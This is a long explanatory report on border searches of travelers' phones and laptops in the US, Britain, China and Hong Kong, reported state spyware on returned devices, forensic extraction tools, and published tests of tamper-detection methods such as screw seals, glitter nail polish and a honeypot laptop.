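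In an advanced search, an officer connects equipment to a device to copy or analyze its contents. This requires a senior supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion that someone has broken a law CBP enforces or a national security concern. Connecting equipment only to bypass a password or encryption doesn't count as an advanced search, so CBP's own rules allow it to break into a locked phone without suspecting the owner of anything, as long as an officer then searches the phone by hand.

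Travelers can usually stay nearby during a search, but they have no right to watch it. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), a timeline of policy changes and lawsuits, describes a lawsuit by Wilmer Chavarria, who runs a school district in Vermont. He alleges that agents at a Houston airport pressured him into giving up his passwords and then searched his devices out of his sight, so he does not know what they viewed or copied.

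CBP can keep a device after the traveler has left the airport. The normal limit is five days, but managers can extend it repeatedly, and the directive sets no final deadline. Officers can also send the device or a copy of its data to another agency for help with decryption or translation, in some cases without telling the owner.

CBP is supposed to delete its copies within 21 days of finishing the search. It can keep information longer if it has probable cause to believe the information is evidence of a violation, or if the information relates to immigration, customs or other enforcement matters. It can share what it keeps with police forces in the US and abroad.

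Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of US immigration enforcement, has its own border-search policy and does not have to follow CBP's. In September 2025, CBP agents and an HSI officer stopped the immigration lawyer Andrew Lattarulo at Boston's airport, took his phone, copied everything on it and returned the phone after eight days. More than a year later, the government still had the copy, which included privileged client information, and wanted to convert it into a readable format and search it, according to Reason's *Border agents seized and copied an immigration policy critic's phone* (2026). A federal judge blocked the search in November 2026, finding that Lattarulo was likely to prove that the government had retaliated against him for his public statements.

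### What refusing a passcode costs

A US citizen who refuses to unlock a phone can still enter the country, but may face a long delay and temporarily lose the phone. CBP states that it will not turn a citizen away only because it could not inspect a device, according to *美國邊境電子裝置搜查的件數與出國前的判斷* (2026), a Chinese-language guide to US border searches. A checklist cited in the guide warns that officers may keep the device for days to months.

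Permanent residents also risk questions about their immigration status. Visitors risk the most, because CBP can consider a refusal when deciding whether to admit them. An engineer working in the United States on a visa therefore has much less freedom to protect an employer's files than a colleague with a US passport.

Wiping a phone during an inspection can have worse consequences than refusing the inspection. Federal prosecutors charged a US citizen with felony obstruction after he gave officers at Atlanta's airport a password that erased his phone. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project calls the case one of the first known of its kind.

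### How US courts disagree

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution normally requires a warrant for a search. Courts have long made an exception at the border, where the government's interest in controlling who and what enters is strongest. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether that reasoning applies at the border.

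Eleven travelers brought one of the main challenges to border searches of devices, *Alasaad v. Mayorkas*. One of them was Sidd Bikkannavar, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who had given officers in Houston the PIN to a phone the laboratory owned. In 2021 the First Circuit, the appeals court that covers Boston, ruled against the travelers. It held that officers do not need a warrant to search a device at the border, or suspicion to conduct a basic search.

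The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, held in *United States v. Cano* (2019) that officers may search a phone without a warrant only to find contraband stored on it, such as child sexual abuse images, and not to gather evidence of other crimes. In the Fourth Circuit, which covers Dulles airport near Washington, officers need a warrant for a forensic search unless they suspect an offense related to the purposes of border control. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Miami, requires no suspicion even for a forensic search.

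In August 2026 George Anibowei, an immigration lawyer whose phone officers have searched at least five times, asked the Supreme Court to settle whether border searches of phones require a warrant. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Anibowei, 2026) lists six circuits that never require one and two that sometimes do. A month later the Second Circuit, which covers New York, became the seventh that never does when it upheld Alisigwe's conviction for bank fraud. The court reasoned that a phone is property, and that officers need no suspicion to search property at the border. It found that *Riley* did not apply because that case was based on the risks of an arrest, such as harm to officers. One of the three judges agreed with the result but objected to treating phone searches as routine.

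Anibowei argues that phone searches do little to stop smuggling, because a smuggler can store illegal data in the cloud, cross with a clean phone and download it afterward. This is a good point about careful people, but phone searches do catch some offenders. Alisigwe was still carrying an incriminating WhatsApp message when officers searched his phone in 2021, two years after the first search. It is harder to decide whether catching some offenders justifies searching people whom nobody suspects.

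The government waived its right to respond to the petition, according to the Supreme Court's docket. The court has never ruled on phone searches at the border. Travelers have little protection against manual searches for now, whatever the court decides about forensic ones. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit joined the other circuits in holding that manual searches require no suspicion. The Seventh Circuit reaffirmed the rule that month, according to the National Law Review's *Your Phone Can Be Searched at the Border Without a Warrant* (2026).

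### Britain, China and Hong Kong

In Britain, refusing to give a password can be a crime even for a citizen. Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000 lets police at ports and airports question travelers, without any suspicion, to determine whether they are involved in terrorism. They can hold a traveler for up to six hours and copy the traveler's devices. Muhammad Rabbani, the director of the campaign group Cage, withheld his passwords at Heathrow. He said he was protecting a client's confidential evidence of torture, but a London court convicted him in 2017.

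Schedule 3 to the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019 gives police similar powers to look for hostile activity on behalf of foreign states. It also covers threats to the UK's economic well-being that affect national security. Police could therefore use it to examine an engineer who might be carrying valuable technology to a foreign government.

China's Ministry of State Security introduced rules on inspecting electronic devices in July 2024. State security officers can inspect devices as part of counter-espionage work. They need approval from a senior official at city level or above, and can inspect devices on the spot in urgent cases. The ministry denied that officers would check the phones of ordinary travelers as they arrived. The powers also apply away from the border, so a business visitor could face an inspection at a hotel or office.

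Since Hong Kong changed its national security rules in March 2026, anyone who refuses to give police a password in a national security investigation can face up to a year in prison and a fine of HK$100,000 (about US$13,000). The US consulate warned that the rules also apply to people who are only changing planes there. The American advice to refuse and accept losing the phone would therefore be dangerous in Hong Kong or Britain.

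### How often CBP searches devices

CBP's fiscal year runs from October to September. The figures for 2026 cover the first nine months.

| Fiscal year | All searches | Basic | Advanced | Advanced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5,085 | 2,800 | 2,285 | 45% |
| 2024 | 47,047 | 42,725 | 4,322 | 9% |
| 2025 | 55,318 | 50,922 | 4,396 | 8% |
| 2026 (October–June) | 52,081 | 47,517 | 4,564 | 9% |

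The 2026 figures, which CBC News obtained, are 32% higher than those for the same months a year earlier, according to *US border device search figures and the unlock decision before travel* (2026). CBP had already carried out more advanced searches in nine months than in all of 2025. But most of the growth since 2012 has been in manual searches, which rose about eighteenfold by 2025 while forensic searches roughly doubled. The comparison is approximate because CBP has changed its definitions. Searches of US citizens' devices rose from 8,657 in 2023 to 13,590 in 2025, when they made up about a quarter of the total.

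More than 419 million travelers entered the country in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide for Chinese companies, *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices*. Dividing 55,318 searches by 419 million arrivals gives 0.013%, or about one search for every 7,600 arrivals. CBP has put the share at less than 0.01%, according to Burgess and Cameron's *CBP Searched a Record Number of Phones at the US Border*. That is slightly too low based on these figures, but CBP is right that searches are rare.

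This average is a poor guide to a particular traveler's risk, because officers do not choose people at random. The 419 million arrivals include people who drive across the Mexican or Canadian border every day. CBP sends about 3% of travelers to a second, closer inspection, according to Steptoe. If all the searches happened during those inspections, the rate in that group would be about one in 230.

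Anibowei's case shows how far one traveler's risk can be from the average. If CBP picked travelers at random, someone who arrived 100 times would have about a three in a trillion chance of being searched at least five times. *Judge Blocks ICE From Searching Immigration Lawyer's Phone* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Lattarulo's law partner had returned from the same weekend trip a day earlier without incident. A government that wanted one engineer's files could search that engineer on every trip, and the national search rate would barely change.

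The count also depends on officers recording each search. An audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found gaps in the records and two legally required measures that CBP had never tracked. CBP contests the findings, according to Bureaucracy Times' *CBP Border Device Searches and the Tally Nobody Kept* (2026). Even a perfect count would not show how often officers copied trade secrets or what happened to those secrets afterward. Britain publishes figures on its Schedule 7 stops, but China publishes no comparable count of device searches. US national laboratories have reported some seizures of staff devices abroad.

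### The apps that officials left behind

In 2019, reporters from news organizations including *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* obtained an app that Chinese border officers were installing on travelers' phones. The officers worked at a crossing from Kyrgyzstan into Xinjiang, where China was heavily surveilling the mostly Muslim Uyghur population. They asked travelers to unlock their phones and then took the phones away.

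The Android app, known as BXAQ or Fengcai, collected contacts, text messages, call records, calendar entries and a list of the phone's other apps, and sent them to a server. It also compared files on the phone with a list of more than 70,000 digital fingerprints. Researchers matched some of the fingerprints to Islamic State propaganda, but they matched others to writings by the Dalai Lama and a song by a Japanese metal band. Officers connected iPhones to a separate handheld scanner.

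Officers were apparently meant to delete the app before they returned the phone, but they sometimes forgot, which is how the reporters got a copy. When an officer did delete it, the traveler would have had no icon to find, even though the data had already been taken.

Massistant, which the US security company Lookout described in July 2025, is a similar tool for Chinese police, made by the forensics company Meiya Pico (now SDIC Intelligence). An officer must have the unlocked phone in hand and connect it to a computer running matching software. Massistant collects location data, photos, audio, contacts, texts, and messages from apps such as Signal and Telegram. Their encryption protects messages in transit, but not on an unlocked phone, which must be able to display them. Massistant can also accept some permission prompts by itself, much like the malicious chargers built in Graz.

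Massistant is meant to remove itself when the officer unplugs the cable. Lookout found that the removal sometimes fails, and people in China had posted online about finding the app after police handled their phones. The samples Lookout studied dated from 2019 to 2023, so they may not reflect what police use now. They show what the tool could do, but not how many foreign business travelers it has been used on.

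Both apps were made to copy data quickly, not to keep spying after the owner got the phone back. Finding one is good evidence that officials searched the phone, but not finding one is only weak evidence that they didn't, because the app removes itself when it works properly. Investigators have also found lasting spyware, a separate danger, on returned phones.

### What commercial tools can extract

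Police and border agencies elsewhere buy extraction tools from companies such as the Israeli firm Cellebrite and the maker of Graykey. How much these tools can extract depends mainly on whether the phone is locked. They can usually copy nearly everything the owner can see on an unlocked phone, and sometimes also deleted messages and app records that are hidden from the owner.

If the owner of a locked phone has unlocked it since it last started, the tool has to exploit a flaw in the phone's software to get past the lock. Otherwise, the tool also has to guess the passcode to reach most personal files.

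Extraction results vary with the phone's model and software version. According to details leaked in October 2025, Cellebrite's tools could extract data from Google's Pixel 6 through Pixel 9 in every lock state, although they could reach only limited data before the first unlock after a restart and could not guess the passcode. They failed on phones with recent versions of GrapheneOS, a hardened version of Android.

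The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US group that trains journalists in digital security, says makers of extraction tools can take months to find a usable flaw. It therefore recommends installing updates before a trip and switching the phone off before reaching the border, according to the Chinese-language guide. These steps make forced extraction harder but don't help a traveler who gives the officer the passcode. A laptop with BitLocker also needs a startup PIN.

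### What employers can do

CBP gives legal files more protection than trade secrets. If a traveler says a device holds privileged material, officers must contact CBP's lawyers before searching it, and a separate team normally sorts the privileged files from the rest. Officers must treat business information as confidential, but they can still read it and, in an advanced search, copy it.

CBP says it searches devices partly to find export-controlled information and stolen proprietary information. Searches can also take place when a traveler leaves the United States, according to EB5 Insights' *CBP Electronic Device Searches at the Border* (2026). An engineer with legitimate access to controlled designs could therefore have to explain why those designs are on a laptop.

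The rule against reading cloud data does not protect the recent email, chats and working copies of code that laptops and phones store locally. Airplane mode blocks an officer's access only to files that exist solely on a server. A complete copy of a laptop may also contain session tokens. CBP forbids its officers to use passcodes or "other means of access" to reach remote data, which seems to cover tokens. Another country's border agency may have no such rule, or may ignore the one it has.

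The most reliable protection is to carry little data. Many US universities lend staff clean devices or have them work through a remote desktop, and legal organizations give lawyers similar advice, according to Anibowei. Travelers who take their own phones can move sensitive files off them, empty the trash and log out of accounts before they leave home, so that unlocking the phone exposes little. However, Anibowei now leaves his work phone behind when he goes abroad, so clients lose their main way of reaching him.

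Employers should also decide before the trip whether an employee will unlock a device and whom to call. It would be unfair to expect a visa holder to refuse, or anyone to refuse in a country that can jail them for it.

After a border search, the employer can end the employee's sessions and change passwords the same day. Nadine could have asked for this on Monday, as soon as the officer gave her devices back. Remotely wiping a device that officers still hold would be much riskier, because prosecutors could treat it as destroying evidence.

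## Reported device compromises of travelers in China and Russia

By 2007, US officials were warning that spies in China might copy or infect visitors' phones and laptops. Few of the public cases include a technical examination that outsiders can check. The strongest forensic evidence comes from cases in Russia and Serbia involving activists, a journalist and a detainee. The cases involving visiting officials and executives rest mostly on people's accounts, some given under oath and others anonymously.

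A forensic report is the best evidence here because it describes the spyware, so another laboratory can test the findings. Sworn testimony is also strong because the other side can question the witness. An official statement or a named witness at least puts someone's reputation at stake, but readers cannot judge how an anonymous source learned something. The grade can differ within one case, because someone who knows that a phone disappeared may not know who took it.

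### The commerce secretary's laptop

US Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez went to Beijing for trade talks in December 2007. *Chinese May Have Hacked U.S. Laptop*, a May 2008 Associated Press story carried by CBS News, reported that US authorities were investigating whether Chinese officials had secretly copied a government laptop during the trip. According to anonymous sources, someone had left the laptop unattended, and the authorities were also investigating whether the Chinese had used its contents to try to break into Commerce Department computers.

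Nextgov's *China Hacks Commerce Secretary's Laptop?* (2008) quotes a different account from the magazine National Journal. An unnamed computer-security expert said investigators had found spyware on devices used by Gutierrez and possibly by others in the delegation. The spyware was designed to send out the devices' contents at regular intervals. A second unnamed source supported this account. An intruder could have both copied the laptop's contents and infected it, but the two reports describe different evidence.

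The expert also said the code was identical to code from the devices of several senior American executives who had been to China on business. This is the most important claim in the case for business travelers, but outsiders cannot check it without the code or the names of the companies.

Gutierrez confirmed that there was an investigation and declined to say more. No named person with direct knowledge confirmed anything else. Russ Knocke, a Department of Homeland Security spokesman, said that nothing substantiated an actual compromise and that he could find no record of an investigation by his department. The AP's sources had described government computer specialists rushing to the Commerce Department at least three times after the trip. Knocke counted eight visits but said none concerned laptops or the trip. China's foreign ministry called the reports "totally groundless", according to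 ABC News' *China denies hacking U.S. government computer*.

### The prime minister's aide in Shanghai

A month after Gutierrez's trip, an aide to the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, lost a BlackBerry in Shanghai. *Downing Street aide in Chinese 'honeytrap' sting* (Porter, 2008) reported that the aide had met a woman in a disco and taken her to his hotel room. The next morning he reported the phone, which held his emails, missing. An unnamed British official told the Sunday Times that the incident had "all the hallmarks" of a Chinese intelligence operation, according to Christian Today's *China rejects report on Brown aide 'honeytrap'*. China's foreign ministry called the story fictitious, and Brown's office also denied it, NZ Herald reported.

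Five years later Damian McBride, Brown's former press adviser, described the evening in a memoir. In a passage quoted in IBTimes UK's *Britain's G20 officials warned to not have sex with China's spies*, McBride recalls watching a colleague leave with one of the women. The man woke up without his BlackBerry and half the contents of his briefcase. This account makes the loss hard to dismiss, despite the earlier denial from Brown's office. But McBride did not see who took the phone, and an ordinary thief would have had the same opportunity as a spy.

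Theft is also a clumsy way to spy, because the owner notices and the employer can cut off the phone's access. British rules generally barred officials from keeping classified information on a BlackBerry, so the thief may have got only unclassified email.

### Aviation engineers invited to dinner

The best evidence about business travelers comes from the trial of Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. A US jury convicted him in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to steal aviation trade secrets. Xu and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign aviation companies to give talks in China, and paid them a fee and their travel costs. Chinese specialists met Xu before each visit to learn which technology he wanted, and afterward they assessed what he had obtained.

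According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Espionage*, Xu worked with other officers to hack or copy computers in guests' hotel rooms while the ministry took the guests to dinner. The hosts therefore knew where the guests were and could influence when they returned. Nadine left her laptop in her room during a three-hour dinner with the company she was visiting, which would have given such a team plenty of time.

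The department does not name anyone whose laptop Xu's colleagues copied during a dinner, but it does describe an attack on an employee of the French aircraft engine maker Safran. The employee, project manager Frederic Hascoet, had gone to China in January 2014 to oversee a joint venture. WCPO's *Prosecutors tie alleged spymaster Yangun Xu to malware attack* reports his testimony that his laptop became infected during the visit. Safran's IT department told him it had a virus, took it away and replaced the hard drive.

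Prosecutors presented evidence that Xu had told a recruit inside the company's Chinese plant to infect the laptop, hoping to reach the company's network in France. He also gave instructions to destroy the malware afterward. A separate indictment, quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice, alleges that officers from the ministry's Jiangsu branch, where Xu worked, directed hackers and company insiders from 2010 to 2015. Even if a traveler never leaves a laptop in a hotel room, someone can infect it at the host's office, where colleagues have ordinary reasons to be near it.

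The verdict does not prove every part of this account. When the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Xu* (2024), it explained that the jurors had to agree that Xu joined a conspiracy and that one of its members did something to advance it. They did not have to agree on which act. Xu's use of a false name and his plans for another engineer's laptop are hard to reconcile with his defense that he wanted only public information.

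That engineer was David Zheng of GE Aviation, who was by then cooperating with the FBI. Xu asked Zheng to send a list of the files on his work computer and then to bring the computer to Europe. When Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, he had blank memory cards, a card reader and an empty hard drive. He had traveled to a third country to copy the laptop and expected Zheng to help. Encryption and a tamper seal would not have protected GE from an employee who was willing to unlock the machine.

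### Warnings and secondhand stories

In a December 2007 speech, Joel Brenner, then the head of US counterintelligence, described an American financial executive's trip to Beijing. CBS News reports that the executive had detected attempts to install monitoring software on his handheld computer and had counted five "beacons" on it between leaving his plane and reaching his hotel room. Brenner was in a position to know about such attacks, but he was repeating the account of someone he did not name, and it is unclear whether any of the attempts succeeded.

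Brenner was more worried about software that could install itself in a second or two and then spread to the employer's server when the traveler collected email. He recommended throwaway phones for business trips to China. Some regular visitors later took similar precautions. *Traveling Light in a Time of Digital Thievery* (Perlroth, 2012) described how Kenneth Lieberthal, a China expert at the Brookings Institution, left his own phone and laptop at home and took loaned ones, which he erased before and after each trip. In China he kept the phone with him at all times, disabled its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and switched it off in meetings.

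According to The Fiscal Times' *China's Brazen Use of Cyber-Espionage*, US Senate staff had their devices checked before and after trips to China, and security officers gave them tamper-resistant bags. These precautions show what well-informed travelers feared. The results of the checks would be much better evidence of compromise, because they would cover clean devices as well as any compromised ones.

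Other stories about executives come from people who heard them from the victim. The security consultant Rick Doten told China Business Review about an acquaintance, the technology chief of an unnamed company, whom several people followed around a Chinese city. Each day the man could tell that more than one person had been through his drawers, bags and room safe. Once, when he came back early, two women tried to delay him in the lobby, and he saw them making hurried phone calls as the elevator doors closed.

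A post by the law firm Harris Sliwoski describes an Israeli encryption consultant, called "Lev", whose client in Beijing invited him to lunch and then tried to keep him from leaving. When Lev returned after 90 minutes, his laptop was gone, and someone brought it back later that day. Lev insisted that the Chinese police could never have broken its encryption. He was in Beijing to sell that encryption, so he had an obvious reason to tell the story this way.

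Both stories resemble the method prosecutors described in Xu's case, which makes them more believable. However, neither victim is identified, and the technology chief reported searches of his room rather than a compromised device.

### Kirill Parubets's phone

Russian authorities accused Kirill Parubets, a programmer detained in his own country, of sending money to Ukraine. They searched his apartment in the spring of 2024, held him for 15 days and beat him to get the password to his Android phone. The FSB tried to recruit him as an informant and threatened him with life in prison. According to The Moscow Times (2024), the FSB returned his devices after he agreed to supply information about a friend. He fled the country instead of supplying it.

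Parubets collected the phone at the FSB's headquarters and soon saw a notification he did not recognize. He and First Department, which gives legal help to people accused of treason and espionage in Russia, examined the phone and found an app he had not installed. First Department asked the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, to analyze it.

Citizen Lab's *Something to Remember Us By* (2024) identifies the app as an altered copy of Cube Call Recorder, a genuine call-recording app. The copy had the same icon but requested permissions that the original does not, such as reading text messages, recording the screen and installing other software. Most of the spyware was encrypted inside the app's files and decrypted only when the app ran, which can help it avoid antivirus programs. The spyware could track the phone's location, record calls and keystrokes, copy files and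 saved passwords, and read messages from encrypted apps. The code also contained references to iOS, so there may be an iPhone version.

Many of the spyware's commands matched those of Monokle, which Lookout described in 2019 and linked to a Russian government contractor in St. Petersburg. Citizen Lab concluded that the app was either an updated Monokle or a new program that reused much of its code. The stronger evidence against the FSB is that it had both the phone and the password, and that the app appeared to have been installed while Parubets was in custody. The similar code alone would be weak evidence, since others might have obtained it.

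Parubets was afraid that officers would stop him at the airport. He exported the phone's data and left the phone in Moscow, according to CyberScoop. A less suspicious owner might have kept using it. Citizen Lab warns that such spyware will not always produce a visible alert, and advises people who get a device back from a hostile security service not to trust it until an expert has examined it.

This case shows what a security service can do with an unlocked phone, but it gives little indication of how often Russia does this to visiting executives. A service can also infect devices without taking them, as Secret Blizzard did at foreign embassies through Moscow internet providers.

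### Phones left outside the interview room

Serbian police used a similar method without needing the owner's passcode. In February 2024 officers took the journalist Slaviša Milanov to a police station after a traffic stop and had him leave his phone at the reception desk. When he got it back, its mobile data and Wi-Fi were off. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) reports that the police had unlocked the phone with a Cellebrite tool and installed spyware, which Amnesty named NoviSpy. It could collect personal data and switch on the microphone or camera. The police had never asked Milanov for his passcode or told him they wanted to search the phone.

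Amnesty found that at least three activists and a journalist had NoviSpy installed on their phones while police or the Security Information Agency (BIA) interviewed them. One of the activists had gone to the agency's office to give information about an attack on their organization. A visitor to a company or ministry could easily agree to part with their phone in the same way, as Nadine did when guards put hers in a locker for two hours. NoviSpy runs only on Android, so an attacker would have needed different software for her iPhone.

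Amnesty attributes the spyware to the BIA with high confidence. All the samples it analyzed communicated with servers in Serbia, and one was set up to connect directly to a range of internet addresses associated with the agency. A sample's settings also pointed to a BIA employee who had earlier been linked to Serbia's efforts to buy Android spyware. This evidence makes the attribution firmer than in Parubets's case. The Serbian government did not comment when Amnesty sent it the findings before publication.

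Norway had paid for the Cellebrite tools as part of an aid project, and its foreign ministry called the possible misuse alarming. Amnesty and Google studied logs on a protest organizer's phone and found one of the flaws the tools exploited. The flaw was later patched, but the patch protects only phones that have it installed.

### Spying by Western governments and their allies

Western countries and their allies spy on travelers too. Security experts have warned about Israel and France, according to the Daily Herald's *Business travelers should be on alert for cyber-spying*. In the 1990s, France reportedly bugged first-class airplane cabins to record business travelers. Israeli agents reportedly installed spyware on a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel, and US border officers openly copy data from some travelers' devices.

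Harris Sliwoski's post includes a story from Japan about a lawyer who represented a group the government disliked. He returned to his hotel room to find two men in suits reading the screen of his open laptop. They said they were checking the network and left. The lawyer presumed they were from the security police, but the only evidence is the account he gave the post's author.

The public cases probably make China and Russia look more exceptional than they are. US prosecutors try foreign intelligence officers, as they did Xu, but have little reason to expose operations by their own government or its allies. That bias does not weaken the evidence against Xu or the forensic findings about Parubets's phone.

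### The evidence compared

| Case | Best evidence of what happened | Best evidence of who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Gutierrez's laptop, 2007 | Anonymous sources; a US spokesman said nothing substantiated it | Anonymous sources |
| Financial executive's handheld, reported 2007 | A named official repeating an unnamed executive | None |
| British aide's BlackBerry, 2008 | A named colleague | An anonymous official |
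| Hascoet's laptop, 2014 | Sworn testimony by the victim | Prosecutors' evidence at Xu's trial |
| Aviation guests' laptops in hotel rooms, from 2013 | Justice Department summary of court documents and testimony | The same summary |
| Technology chief and "Lev", undated | Secondhand stories | The victims' suspicions |
| Parubets's phone, 2024 | Forensic report | FSB custody and similarities to Monokle |
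| NoviSpy in Serbia, 2024 | Forensic report | Server addresses and settings linked to the BIA |

### Secrecy, poor detection or rarity

Companies may know of more cases than they disclose. Hascoet's laptop became infected in January 2014, and he testified about it in October 2021. A company that announced such an attack would gain little and could alarm its customers and damage its business in China.

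Governments also keep embarrassing cases quiet. Shipman (2025), in *Here be dragons*, quotes an unnamed senior source from the previous British government who said that officials had covered up two very serious spying cases, one involving China and one Russia. Other sources in the article describe hacks of government systems. None of them mentions a traveler's phone or laptop, so the article supports the idea that officials hide spying cases but does not reveal any unreported compromises of travelers' devices.

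Poor detection probably hides more cases than secrecy does. An executive whose phone behaves normally has no reason to send it to a laboratory, whereas Milanov and Parubets each noticed something odd and knew of a group that might help. Amnesty describes only a handful of NoviSpy infections, but it found technical evidence suggesting that the Serbian authorities had targeted dozens, if not hundreds, of devices with the spyware.

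Companies may also destroy evidence of a compromise by taking sensible security measures. Doten advises travelers who suspect a compromise, and don't need to learn what happened, to switch the device off and to destroy or replace a laptop's hard drive when they return. Even if the drive is kept, a careful examination might miss a case in which someone only copied it.

Most business travelers are probably never targeted. Doten says his warnings do not apply to every Western visitor to China and that the risk depends on who they are and what their company does. Xu chose people who worked on particular aviation technology, generally those with connections to China.

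The rarity of device compromises is therefore a good explanation for why most travelers have nothing to report, but it is less convincing for the few engineers whose knowledge a foreign government wants. Xu was one officer in one provincial branch of the ministry, and the Sixth Circuit names six people whom he and his colleagues targeted over about five years. Most of what the public knows about those operations came out because Xu left China to meet an engineer who was working with the FBI.

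## Tests of methods for detecting tampering after a trip

A traveler can check a laptop for signs of tampering after a hotel stay, but few published tests measure how often such checks detect real intrusions or raise false alarms. One security specialist spent two years trying to catch an evil maid attack on real trips and found nothing.

### The honeypot laptop

In February 2016 Micah Lee bought a Lenovo laptop for about $700 to use as bait. In *It’s Impossible to Prove Your Laptop Hasn’t Been Hacked* (The Intercept, 2018), he describes covering the laptop in hacker stickers, packing it in checked luggage and leaving it on the desk in his hotel rooms while he was out. He did his real work on another computer.

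Before each trip, Lee updated the laptop's software, shut the laptop down and connected its drive to a second computer. He then recorded checksums of the drive, which are short codes that change completely if even one byte of the data changes. He also copied the firmware, the program that starts the computer, which is stored on a chip on the main board and is not affected by erasing the drive. Lee kept the laptop off until he got home, then recorded the checksums and copied the firmware again and compared the results. This would not work as well on a laptop in daily use, because normal use constantly changes the drive's contents.

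The firmware comparison raised a false alarm every time. Lee had planned to read the chip from outside, but on this model that meant powering the whole main board, and his equipment could not supply enough power. He had to start the laptop from a USB stick and read the firmware with software, and each start changed the firmware slightly. The copies differed only in an area that stores information about starting from USB. Lee stopped the false alarms by leaving that area out of later comparisons, but an intruder who started the laptop from a USB stick might have left a trace there.

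Lee took the laptop on eight trips, three to Europe and five within the United States. He found eight notices from the Transportation Security Administration that it had searched his luggage, so strangers had the opportunity to tamper with the laptop. He found no tampering. After a trip to Amsterdam in March 2017, for example, all four of the disk checksums he published matched.

Lee's checks covered only the drive and the main firmware, which he considered the easiest parts to alter. They would have missed a recorder wired to the keyboard, altered firmware in the network card, or an intruder who only copied the drive. Lee wondered whether spies had suspected a trap after noticing that he used a different laptop at conferences. He thinks it most likely that nobody tried, because breaking into a room costs far more than sending a phishing email.

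### What eight clean trips can show

If every trip carries the same chance, *p*, of tampering that Lee's checks would detect, the chance of finding none in eight trips is (1 − *p*)⁸. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 31%, so with 95% confidence Lee's result rules out only rates above about 31% per trip.

For larger numbers of trips, the upper bound after *n* clean trips is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. For eight trips, this approximation gives 37.5%, which is a little too high. Bringing the bound down to 1% would take about 300 clean trips.

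Lee left the laptop alone several times on some trips, but he does not say how often. If he did so five times per trip, he had 40 clean absences and the bound would be about 7.5% per absence. That bound is too low, because absences on the same trip are not independent, and a spy service with no interest in Lee early in a trip probably had none later in it.

The bound also applies only to tampering that the checks could detect. If they would have caught half of all tampering, the upper bound on the true rate doubles to 62%. If they would have caught less than 31%, the experiment sets no upper bound. The traveler was an American security specialist visiting Europe and US cities, so the result is weak evidence about the risk to an engineer whose host wants the engineer's files.

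False alarms matter most when tampering is rare. Suppose a check catches 80% of tampering and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean trips. If someone tampers with a laptop on one trip in 1,000, only about one alarm in 63 is real. If it happens on one trip in ten, nearly two-thirds of the alarms are real. The same check could waste a company's time if used on all staff but still be worthwhile for the few a foreign government has targeted.

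Lee retired the laptop and pointed readers to Haven, an Android app that turns a spare phone into a room monitor. Haven uses the phone's camera, microphone and motion sensor to detect changes and alert the owner. Lee says it has plenty of false positives. A housekeeper will set it off as well as an intruder, and the owner still has to work out what the visitor did.

### Seals, glitter and lentils

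An intruder who opens a laptop's case has to remove its screws, so some travelers put seals on them. The seals are meant to reveal an entry, not prevent it. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* reports Johnston and Garcia's tests of 94 seal designs, including 28 adhesive tapes, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They counted a seal as defeated if they could get past it without leaving evidence that its usual inspection would find.

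They defeated all 94 seals. On average, a defeat took 4.3 minutes and $56 worth of tools and supplies, and the fastest took three seconds. More expensive seals were hardly better, with each extra dollar adding less than a second to the time needed to defeat them. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports the same result for 198 more seals. *Chirping Tag and Seal* (2020), a presentation covering 244 designs, gives a median attack time of 43 seconds.

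Those times are for someone who has practiced on the same seal, and an intruder who meets an unfamiliar one in a hotel room would be slower. Johnston and Garcia also thought that inspectors who knew the likely attacks would catch many more of them, but few travelers have that knowledge. Andrew Appel, an expert witness in a lawsuit over New Jersey's voting machines, argues in Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011) that inspectors need lengthy training on each kind of seal. New Jersey replaced its first set of seals after he defeated them, and he worked out how to defeat the new ones in a day or two, according to Freedom to Tinker.

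Glitter nail polish should be harder to copy, because the pieces settle in a different pattern each time. Eric Michaud and Ryan Lackey recommended it in a lecture that Motherboard covered in *It'll Take More Than Glitter Nail Polish to Stop Snooping*. The owner paints the screws and photographs them before the trip and again afterward. When the owner flicks quickly between the two photos, any piece that has moved seems to jump.

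The group dys2p tested glitter nail polish as a seal on screws for *Random Mosaic* (2021). In one version, a sticker covers the screw and the polish seals only the sticker's edge. In one of its first attempts, the group got under the sticker and left only three or four pieces of glitter visibly out of place. Polish applied directly to the screw held up better, but it is hard to photograph in a deep screw hole. At a 2018 contest, a competitor called hoodiePony broke and reattached three of four seals. In a 2022 talk, *Glitter nail polish vs the Evil Maid*, hoodiePony proposed that a real maid could learn the method without long training, using things found at home.

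Four seals are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an unchanged pattern doesn't prove that nobody opened the laptop. A changed pattern is better evidence of tampering, as long as the owner took both photos from the same angle and nothing has chipped the polish.

The dys2p group assumes that skilled attackers can also get past most tamper-evident bags. It suggests burying the device in a transparent box of colored lentils or rice and photographing the box from every visible side. Removing the device disturbs the pattern. Knocking the box does too, so the group recommends standing it on a towel.

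Some business laptops have a switch that registers when someone opens the case. A reader of Gebhard's guide to evil maid attacks added that the screen lid needs protection too, because the webcam's wiring runs through it. Neither a case switch nor a sealed screw detects attacks that need only a USB stick, such as YellowKey, so Gebhard also advises sealing unused ports.

Gebhard also describes a free way to detect a restart on some Linux laptops. The owner types the first few characters of the disk password, leaves the laptop at the prompt, and types only the rest on returning. If the disk unlocks, nobody has restarted the laptop. BitLocker's prompt does not allow this.

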